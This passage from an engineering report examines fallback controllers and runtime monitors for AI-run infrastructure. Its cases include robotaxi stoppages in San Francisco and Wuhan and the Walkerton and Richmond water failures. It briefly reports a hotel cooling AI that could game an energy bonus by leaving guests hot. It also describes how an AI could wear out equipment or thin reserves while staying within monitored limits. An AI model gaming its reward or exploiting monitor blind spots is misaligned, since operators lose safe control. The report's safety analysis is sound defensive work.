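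They also simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. They deliberately undertrained its network. The system left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The fallback could only switch the insulin pump off, because no command can take back a dose. That protects against low blood sugar, which the monitor checked for. But people with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so this default, like the valve closure at Fukushima, protects against only one of the dangers.

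In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues moved from simulation to hardware. They ran a neural network and its fallback on the same chip but in two isolated compartments, and only the network's compartment had internet access. One network balanced an upright pendulum. Every two milliseconds, a monitor checked whether the pendulum was still in the recoverable region and whether the network's commands were arriving on time, so it could respond if the network stopped or gave bad commands. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum before the network took over again.

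A second network drove a rover down a corridor. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the fallback ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the fallback slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. The fallback measured distances with a laser scanner rather than the camera, so a camera fault could not disable it.

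The pendulum's monitor checked only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues note that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction to save computing time and never saw the omission cause a failure. A test on a delivery robot suggests that the omission may not be safe in other systems. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required the robot to stay within 1 metre of its path and made the main controller steer the wrong way. The monitor predicted the robot's position a certain number of steps ahead, each lasting a twentieth of a second.

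| Steps ahead | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | Not tested | 0.81 m | 0.94 m |

The table gives the largest deviation from the path with a single fallback controller, though the idealised figure also includes runs with two. In 4,000 idealised runs, looking one step ahead always kept the robot within its limit, because the simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation. The physical robot had to look ten steps ahead, or half a second. Even then, a version that switched between two fallbacks broke the limit in three of its 43 interventions, by at most 11 centimetres. In most of these tests the faulty main controller was conventional, but Jäger and colleagues also used the design to back up a learned controller on the physical robot.

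The utility would make the equivalent mistake with the tank if it took the seven minutes from the pump's manual. It should time the whole sequence on its own equipment, including an old valve that sticks.

The quality of the AI still matters when a monitor can override it, because a poor controller keeps bringing the plant close to the limit of what the protection can handle. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulated the loss of a transmission line while a learned controller was running a power grid. The controller lasted about 50 of a possible 200 time steps on average. With a shield that vetoed unsafe actions, it lasted 158, but the shield had to step in about 24 times per run and the most heavily loaded line still peaked at 14% over its limit. A controller that divided decisions between levels lasted all 200 steps, and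 the shield stepped in about once every four runs.

Some designs use a filter that adjusts each command just enough to keep the system safe, instead of switching completely to a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, compares these filters with Simplex. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in which a filter enforced limits on altitude, location and acceleration on an F-16 fighter, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. A filter interferes less than a switch, but it needs commands to correct. If the AI crashes or its provider withdraws it, the plant still needs a fallback controller that can run the plant alone.

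### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google has used a similar arrangement to cool several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system, an AI from Google DeepMind. A 2016 version only made recommendations, which the operators found too laborious to carry out by hand. The new version controlled the cooling itself. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient combination that met its safety constraints.

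The AI ran in the cloud, while a conventional control system stayed on site. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The local system then checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. The cooling was fail-degraded, in this report's terms, because without the AI the servers would stay cool but the electricity bill would go up.

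The system cut the energy needed for each unit of cooling by about 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months. Google had confined the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions, which reduced the possible savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the system fell back to conventional control or how it performed when it did, so their account is better evidence for the savings than for the fallback.

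Luo and colleagues later tested a learned controller in two commercial buildings, in trials described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The AI chose setpoints for the existing controllers to follow, and handed control back to them when it could find no safe action. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a hotel's cooling valves. It has so far run only in "shadow" mode, recording its advice for 104 units without acting on it. If it goes live, a fixed rule that the AI cannot alter will stop it from moving any valve by more than 10 percentage points in a five-minute cycle. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real sites has not kept up with progress in the algorithms.

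### A second AI as the fallback

A simple fallback usually performs worse than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this imbalance as fundamental to Simplex, which does not require the two controllers to have the same abilities. A utility that wants full performance after a fault might prefer a second AI, which could make the service fail-operational, but only if the second AI still works correctly when the first one fails.

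Software engineers have tried something similar with N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. In the experiment described in the previous section, Knight and Leveson (1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*) found that 27 versions failed together more often than chance would explain. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*) add that each version was extremely reliable by itself, so testing the versions one at a time would have given little reason to expect the joint failures.

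Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The joint failures limit the benefit of a second version but do not eliminate it.

The idea has become popular again because language models have made programs cheap to write, as the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Language models make shared mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options and each model picks one at random, the two will match a third of the time. Kim and colleagues found substantial correlation between models' errors, and it was higher for more accurate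 models and for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. A utility that buys the two best models available may therefore get less independence than it expects. The size of the effect in a waterworks is unknown, because choosing setpoints is a different task from answering test questions.

Even if a learned fallback's errors are independent of the main AI's, engineers still have to work out when the monitor should switch to it. That depends on the recoverable region, which in turn depends on what the fallback will do in every state. Engineers can predict that behavior for a controller that brakes or starts a pump, but usually not for a large neural network. A second AI from the same provider could also be withdrawn at the same time as the main one. A learned fallback can still be useful as an intermediate step between the main AI and a simple controller. *Synergistic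 Simplex* (2026) recommends redundancy that uses different kinds of algorithm or sensor, because duplicated learned components remain vulnerable to the same design faults.

### Harm that the monitor does not measure

A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers built it to detect. Tsai and Hariri tested this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) with a simulated car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They introduced faults that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel without necessarily bringing it close to a collision. A standard Simplex monitor, which checked only for dangers such as collisions, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its task 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor.

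Tsai and Hariri then used a monitor that also predicted progress and remaining fuel several steps ahead. It detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%. In a smaller test of 36 runs with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%. With the predictive monitor, 30 of the 108 original runs still failed, and the fallback had already taken over in all 30. The fallback could follow its lane and slow down, but in heavy traffic this was often not enough to complete the journey. Better detection would have helped in some of these cases, but most needed a more capable fallback.

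An AI that runs a waterworks could do slow damage in much the same way. It might keep water level, pressure and chlorine within their limits while wearing out one pump by giving it all the difficult work. No single command would be dangerous, so a monitor that checks each command's effects over the next few minutes would accept all of them. Engineers can add slower checks, such as a weekly count of each pump's starts and running hours, but only for kinds of damage they have thought of.

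### False alarms

Moving the switching point further from danger makes the plant safer but produces more unnecessary switches. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side safety zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. Jäger and colleagues had to choose how much of the path ahead their monitor averaged to estimate a bend. A short stretch made the monitor react to sensor noise, and a long one could hide a sharp turn. In Tsai and Hariri's fault-free tests, their monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands at their preferred setting.

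A monitor that checks the plant every five minutes makes 105,120 checks a year. Even if only one in a thousand gives a false alarm, the plant will switch to its fallback about twice a week for no reason. Operators may then raise the alarm threshold or turn the monitor off.

Two false alarms a week are intolerable if the fallback shuts down the waterworks. If the fallback keeps the water flowing at a slightly higher cost, the utility can use a cautious monitor, and each false alarm also tests the fallback. A gap between the threshold for switching to the fallback and the threshold for switching back prevents rapid alternation between the two controllers. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum system returned control to the neural network only when a measure of instability had dropped to a tenth of the level that triggered the fallback.

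Designers who want the most from their AI tend to switch to the backup as late as possible. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a neural controller on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, with a backup that takes over only shortly before a safety violation becomes unavoidable. The paper presents this late switch as a strength. It is efficient if the model of the grid is accurate and the backup works the first time, but if either condition fails, there is no time left to try anything else.

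### Thinner reserves

If a utility rewards an AI for saving money, the AI will tend to use up spare capacity, because spare capacity costs money every day and is rarely needed. Ali and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem while designing their hotel controller. With a bonus for low energy use, the AI could score well by keeping the cooling valve closed while the guests grew hot. They removed the bonus, so the AI lost points for using more energy than a target but gained none for using less.

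Reserves can also shrink while the AI follows every rule. Suppose the operators of the tank in the earlier example used to keep it at about 3.0 metres. If the main pump failed, they had 200 minutes before the level reached 1.0 metre. An AI then learns to pump only when electricity is cheapest, and regularly lets the level fall to 1.25 metres. The monitor does not intervene, because its switching point is 1.2 metres. But a pump failure at that level leaves only 25 minutes, and the standby pump takes 20 minutes to start. If the standby pump fails to start and a technician needs another hour to fix it, the town loses pressure. At the old level, the repair would have been finished with two hours to spare.

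The fallback controller in this example has not changed, and it would still pass any test run with a full tank. Power grids have the same weakness. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested safety filters that keep a grid's frequency within limits by adjusting the output of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The filters worked in detailed simulations, but the frequency could still go outside the limits when the inverters could not supply any more power.

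The obvious reply is to make the reserve a fixed constraint on the AI. For the tank, the floor should cover the standby pump's 20 minutes and the technician's hour:

$$1.0 + 0.01 \times (20 + 60) = 1.8 \text{ metres}.$$

If the town can drain the tank twice as fast on a hot day, the floor rises to 2.6 metres. This is the grace-period rule from the first section with a pessimistic takeover time. It also applies Sha's point about the Boeing 777 to a utility, by letting the AI act freely only while the fallback could take over.

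The constraint should sit in the local controller, outside the learned model. Researchers have ways to train an AI to respect limits, but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that these methods need much more work before they can provide the hard guarantees that safety-critical plants require. A few lines of conventional code can stop the tank level from dropping below 1.8 metres whatever the AI commands, as long as the pumps can keep up.

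Engineers should also expect the AI to run close to any floor they set. Human operators might have let the level fall to 1.8 metres once or twice a year, but an AI that saves money by running low could do so every evening. The floor therefore has to be high enough that the utility would accept losing the AI at that level on any day. Staff could check whether the floor is right through regular drills in which they switch the AI off at the lowest level it normally uses.

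Limits on the AI's commands can't protect every reserve. A utility can still sell its standby pump, stop stocking spare parts or cut the night shift because the AI has made them look unnecessary. It may also be tempted to lower the tank's minimum level, which costs money every day to maintain and can be lowered by changing one number. Google planned to widen its AI's operating range as confidence grew, which was reasonable for a company cooling its own servers. A water company that does the same should first recalculate what its fallback can handle, because years of good performance by the AI are not evidence of what the standby pump can do.

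## Driverless taxis that stopped in the San Francisco blackout

A fallback can run out of capacity even when every part of it works. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses remote human agents as part of its fallback. A car that is unsure how to proceed can ask an agent for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, requests came in faster than the agents could answer them. Cars waiting for a reply blocked traffic, and stalled taxis held up buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

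### The evening of 20 December

The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E had no power, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. PG&E blamed a fire at a substation. Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city.

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can cross safely. The car stays where it is until the agent replies, and the agent doesn't steer it. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. They had worked well in smaller outages.

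Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. It reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began calling some cars back to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

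In those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a count that Waymo says includes ordinary traffic delays. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the other cases, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings, so the cars handled individual junctions fairly well.

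The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. Earlier, firefighters had to move one at the burning substation, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests.

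Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the Chinatown fire at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Clearing hundreds of cars from jammed streets takes much longer than ordering them off the road, and incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

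The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city also believes its count of incidents is too low, because staff were too busy to record them all.

### How the queue grew

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The following example uses a similar ratio, but its numbers are invented. A fleet has 800 cars and 20 agents. Each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so the 20 agents can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours, so about seven requests arrive each minute. The agents are busy for a sixth of their time, and cars hardly ever wait.

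In a blackout, each moving car asks once every 10 minutes. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the agents can answer. The queue grows, but a car in the queue sends no new requests, so growth slows and eventually stops. If $N$ is the number of cars, $c$ the number of requests the agents can answer each minute and $\tau$ the minutes a car drives between requests, the overloaded system settles at

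$$\text{cars moving} = c\tau, \qquad \text{cars stopped} = N - c\tau.$$

Half the fleet is then stationary. About 250 cars stop in the first ten minutes, so the company has little time to notice the problem and react.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 120 minutes | 3 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout | 10 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
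| Worse blackout | 5 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout, but cars ask a quarter as often | 40 minutes | 10 | 30 seconds |

The company staffed its help desk on the assumption that cars would need help at different times. A blackout makes them all need help at once, so it is a common-cause failure even though no car is broken. Sharing help-desk agents between cities provides more reserve staff when only one city has a problem, but not when a software fault affects every city.

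Clearing real streets is harder than the formula implies, because the order in which cars are freed matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He suspects that companies in this industry often lack good systems for prioritizing requests when they receive too many. If staff handle requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance could wait behind hundreds that are blocking nobody. Waymo told the city that the same surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

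The stop-or-continue rule from the first section bases the harm of stopping on how long the outage lasts. For a fleet, the harm also depends on how many vehicles stop together, and one more stopped vehicle can increase it sharply. On a street with two lanes in their direction, drivers can go around one stopped taxi, but two side by side block both lanes. Power grids can have a similar problem when many devices disconnect at once to protect themselves (see the later section on the Iberian blackout). A company whose AI runs 200 small waterworks with one on-call crew would also face it if a bad update or a withdrawal affected all 200 on the same morning.

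### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car's driving system can't continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder, to reach a minimal risk condition. That term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and the standard isn't presented as dealing with safety.

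A minimal risk condition need not be a safe state. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes it as the least risky option in the situation, which may still be too risky, as when a car stops in a motorway lane because it can't reach the shoulder. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the condition does not guarantee that the car will stay out of other people's way. The Stolte taxonomy allows for this by assessing a stopped car together with its surroundings.

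Kröger and Brettin also found that the rules barely cover how a car should leave the condition. European rules let it move again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the original problem has gone. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires some human involvement. Requiring a person is sensible for one car with a faulty sensor, but if a whole fleet stops, every car needs a person's attention before it can restart, and the queue forms again.

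They suggest that perhaps a car shouldn't drive on a stretch of road where its emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive there perfectly well. Like the recoverable region in the previous section, this limits the main system to places where the fallback can still keep people safe. For a fleet, the limit would have to cover the number of cars in a neighbourhood as well as the roads they use.

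It is unclear whether a Waymo car waiting for an answer was in a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify the car. A "level 4" system handles its own failures, while a "level 3" system needs a person ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He has spent four years trying to add a minimum standard to the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

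### The Cruise collision

A driverless car can also do harm by moving again after it has stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

The Cruise car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) reported that Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision, to reduce danger and disruption. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again towards a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because it detected that a wheel was slipping. Koopman's timeline shows that remote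 staff connected within five seconds of the impact, which was too late because the car was already moving.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because of a dispute over how openly the company had described the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software.

Two months before the collision, about ten robotaxis had stopped together in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. If so, a change meant to keep traffic moving made the harm from the collision worse.

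Whether a driverless car should wait for remote help by default depends on the situation. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for help after any collision. Crashes are rare and usually happen one at a time, so an agent will normally be free, and moving without checking is extremely dangerous because someone may be under the car. At a dark junction with no collision, moving is less dangerous, and hundreds of cars may be waiting for the same agents. In the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for remote help jammed the streets.

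### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

The best-documented fleet-wide stoppage of 2026 happened without a blackout. On 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and suspected a system failure, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The cars didn't pull over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads.

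Fortune (2026) described passengers as trapped for up to two hours. A traffic officer said in a video cited by GDN Online that the doors did open, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. A few weeks later, China's government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which prevented companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities.

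In San Francisco, delays at the human help desk held up the cars, and most recovered as soon as they got an answer. In Wuhan, a fault apparently disabled the cars themselves, so letting them cross junctions without human approval would not have helped. Those cars needed an independent onboard fallback that could at least steer them to the side of the road.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car with a flat battery can't move out of an ambulance's way, even if a remote agent responds immediately.

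### Was the caution a mistake?

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that Waymo's cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them cross without human confirmation. The thousands of successful crossings support his argument, though Waymo has not disclosed how many involved an agent. Human confirmation can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on remote assistance from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

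Waymo has largely adopted Riggs's remedy. Its product director told a city hearing in March that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to send requests about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service, so the alert could save a lot of time.

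Critics doubt that a fix for blackouts will be enough. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California loses power all the time and that this was not an edge case. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Rubble and fallen wires would create problems that a blackout marker doesn't address, and the phone network might fail too. Some experts first suspected that lost phone signals had caused the December jams. Waymo instead blames the backlog, but Smith notes that cars that depend on remote help would get none if all wireless communication failed.

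Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull off the road if they can't reach remote staff. The cars can do this without a network, but only if there is somewhere to pull over. Kröger and Brettin, whose study covers private cars, warn that the shoulder may not have enough space for several vehicles from a fleet at once.

San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. This seems right, because the danger comes from many cars stopping at once, which testing a single car cannot reveal. The city also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo at first withheld its number of stoppages as a trade secret, then released it three weeks later. At the March hearing, it apologised for the disruption but would not reveal its ratio of remote staff to cars.

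According to AI Directory, California's Department of Motor Vehicles planned rules for July 2026 that would require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and would let officials keep driverless cars out of an area. The rules would shorten the wait on the hotline, but someone would still have to move a stopped car.

Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the December blackout. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026 because they had trouble with manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes. California had barred the robotaxis from its freeways earlier that month.

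## Water treatment: Walkerton and Richmond

A waterworks can fail by continuing when it should stop, as Cruise's robotaxi did, or by stopping when it should continue, as Waymo's cars did. In Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, Canada, a well kept supplying water in May 2000 after bacteria had overwhelmed its chlorine treatment, and seven people died. In Richmond, Virginia, a power cut in January 2025 stopped the city's treatment plant, and homes had low pressure or no water for about three days. AI played no part in either failure, but a waterworks that loses its AI must also either keep the water flowing or shut it off.

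### Walkerton: a well that should have stopped

Walkerton had about 4,800 residents and took its water from three wells. Between 8 and 12 May 2000, 134 mm of rain fell. It carried bacteria from manure on a nearby farm into Well 5, which was shallow and drew on fractured rock. More than 2,300 people fell ill, and 27 of them developed a complication that can cause kidney failure, according to O'Connor's *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002).

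The operators added chlorine at Well 5, but routinely less than Ontario required, and the bacteria and other organic matter used it all up. A simple test would almost certainly have shown that no chlorine was left in the treated water. But for more than 20 years staff had skipped the test on most days and written made-up results in the log, and they skipped it on 13, 14 and 15 May.

O'Connor concluded that daily testing would very probably have limited the outbreak, and that continuous monitors for chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) would have prevented it. The monitors would have sounded an alarm. They would very probably also have shut the well automatically, because nobody staffed it around the clock and the town had two other wells.

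Well 7 had no working chlorinator that week, and the general manager later told officials that an electrical storm had knocked out Well 6 over the weekend. An automatic shut-off at Well 5 might therefore have left the town relying on unchlorinated water from Well 7. That would still have been far better than using Well 5, since later tests found no *E. coli* in the untreated water at Wells 6 and 7, but the operators couldn't have known that at the time.

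A laboratory told the general manager on 17 May that samples had tested positive for *E. coli*. He hid the results and assured health officials that the water was fine. The officials told residents to boil their water on 21 May, about nine days after the contamination began. O'Connor estimates that a warning two days earlier would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

### How much chlorine is enough

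Chlorine takes time to kill microbes, so engineers measure disinfection by multiplying the concentration of chlorine by the time it stays in contact with the water. They call the result CT:

$$CT = C \times T.$$

CT is the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time, so 0.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for 30 minutes gives a CT of 15 mg·min/L. Ontario's rule in 2000 required 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes, a CT of 7.5 mg·min/L. O'Connor found that meeting this rule would have killed substantially more than 99% of the bacteria at Walkerton. Killing some parasites requires a much higher CT.

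$C$ is the residual, meaning the chlorine left after some has reacted with dirt and microbes. Suppose a works adds 1.5 mg/L and the water uses up 1.0 mg/L, which leaves the required 0.5 mg/L. After a storm, the water uses up all 1.5 mg/L. The residual and the CT are then zero, but a watchdog on the dosing pump would not detect the failure because the pump is running as before.

$T$ depends on the flow. A works that supplies 40 million litres a day needs a contact tank of about 830,000 litres to hold the water for 30 minutes. If output rises to 60 million litres a day, the water passes through in 20 minutes, and the residual has to rise to 0.75 mg/L to keep the CT at 15.

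This affects what an AI should control. If it sets the dose, as in the first section's example, a storm can use up the residual after the AI stops. If the AI instead sets a target for the residual, the local controller measures what is left in the water and raises the dose itself. The works can then still disinfect properly if the AI stops during a storm, as long as the sensor is accurate and the dosing pump has spare capacity.

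A sensor shortly after the dosing point gives the works up to half an hour to stop the flow before poorly treated water leaves the contact tank. In practice the time is shorter, because some water moves through the tank faster than the rest. A sensor at the tank's outlet detects the problem only when the water is already leaving.

### Richmond: eighty minutes without power

Richmond's plant lost power at 5:45 am on 6 January 2025, during a winter storm. It had two supply lines from different substations, and the second line never failed. But for more than 20 years the city had saved money by running the plant on one line in winter and relying on an automatic switch to connect the other. A coil in that switch had burned out. The backup generators needed an electrician to start them, and none was on site. The electrical supervisor arrived after about 45 minutes and restored power at 7:05, according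 to *Richmond Water Crisis Root Cause Analysis* (2025), which the engineering firm SEH wrote for the state health department.

The city had hours of treated water in storage, so an 80-minute power cut need not have affected its customers. The lasting damage was in the plant's basement. In Richmond, water runs down through the filters by gravity into small underground tanks called clearwells, and electric pumps lift it out again. When the power failed, the pumps stopped but water kept flowing in at about 160,000 litres a minute. SEH estimates that a clearwell overflows in less than three minutes under these conditions. The reactor at Fukushima similarly kept producing heat after it was shut down.

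The control system was designed to close the outlet valves on all the filters if the mains failed. Each valve had an electric motor with a backup battery supply. Closing the valves took more than a minute, but the batteries were too old to last that long, so the valves stayed open.

Nobody could safely close the valves by hand, because they were on the lowest level, which flooded first. Within ten minutes, the water was about six feet above the basement floor. The emergency checklist included starting portable pumps, which could remove only about a twelfth of the incoming water, but had no steps for the valves. Staff later closed the inlet gates on 19 filters by hand, which took at least half an hour. By then the water had damaged pump motors and electrical equipment. The plant returned to full output 66 hours after the power failed.

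SEH judged that an electrician on site would probably not have saved the basement, because diagnosing the fault and restoring power would still have taken at least 50 minutes. In the first section's terms, the takeover time was much longer than the three-minute grace period, so only an automatic response could have worked.

SEH's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) calls the valve system a "failsafe" and blames the disaster on the city's failure to test it. The term overstates the system's safety, because in a power failure the valves could close only if a battery still worked. A fail-safe railway signal, by contrast, turns red when it loses power. The batteries had no maintenance schedule, even though the plant had backup power problems in 2021 and 2022.

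In the 2022 incident, a faulty backup power unit took down the control system for five hours, and water apparently also overflowed from a clearwell. If so, losing the control computers was enough to flood the building, without a storm or a power cut. If an AI balanced the filters against the pumps at such a plant and failed with no backup to take over, the plant would have the same three-minute grace period.

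The City of Richmond (2025), summarising its own consultant's findings, emphasised the winter power arrangement and the failed switch. But The Richmonder's *State will put Richmond water plant on corrective plan* reported that the state's investigators named the batteries as the root cause. Fixing either problem would have prevented the crisis. Every plant loses power eventually, though, so how the valves behave without power matters more when choosing a default.

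### Storage as a grace period

Stored water is what allows a waterworks to stop at all. If a town has 20 million litres of treated water and uses 40 million litres a day, it can manage without the works for

$$\frac{20}{40} \times 24 = 12 \text{ hours}.$$

The time increases quickly if the works can still produce something. With storage $V$, daily demand $D$ and daily production $P$, the supply lasts

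$$T_{grace} = \frac{V}{D-P} \times 24 \text{ hours}.$$

If the works produces 15 million litres a day, the same storage lasts about 19 hours. If residents also cut their use to 25 million litres a day, it lasts 48 hours. A works that keeps running at reduced output after losing its AI can therefore give its staff much longer to fix the problem than one that shuts down completely.

Only part of the water in a tank is usable, because the pressure falls before the tank is empty and firefighters need a reserve. Storage can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the treatment plant. Half of Richmond's largest reservoir was out of service for roof repairs, and SEH found that the city had less than 12 hours of usable storage on a typical day. The other half would have added 13 or 14 hours. This would have shortened the outage but not prevented it, because repairs to the plant took much longer.

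Two very different grace periods applied that morning: several hours before the city's taps ran dry, and less than three minutes before the basement flooded. If the valves had closed, filtering would have stopped and the city could have relied on stored water while the electrician worked. Richmond lost its supply because one part of the plant failed to stop, so the case is not an argument against stopping, even though the harm came from a lack of water.

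### Defaults for each part

A single default for the whole works would therefore be a mistake. The table gives the defaults that best fit the two cases, but engineers would have to adapt them to each site.

| Part | If the AI stops | If local control or power fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing | Local controller holds a preset residual | Stop dosing, and stop the untreated flow |
| Coagulant dosing (makes dirt clump together) | Preset dose for the water's cloudiness, in proportion to flow | Stop the filters it serves |
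| Fluoride dosing | Preset low dose, or off | Off |
| Filter outlet valves | Local controller balances flow and tank level | Close, using stored energy |
| Pumps that draw from a tank | Run on tank level | Stop before the tank empties |
| Pumps that supply the town | Run on pressure or reservoir level | Start on standby power, then run by hand |
| Storage | Refill to the normal maximum | Supply the town by gravity where possible |

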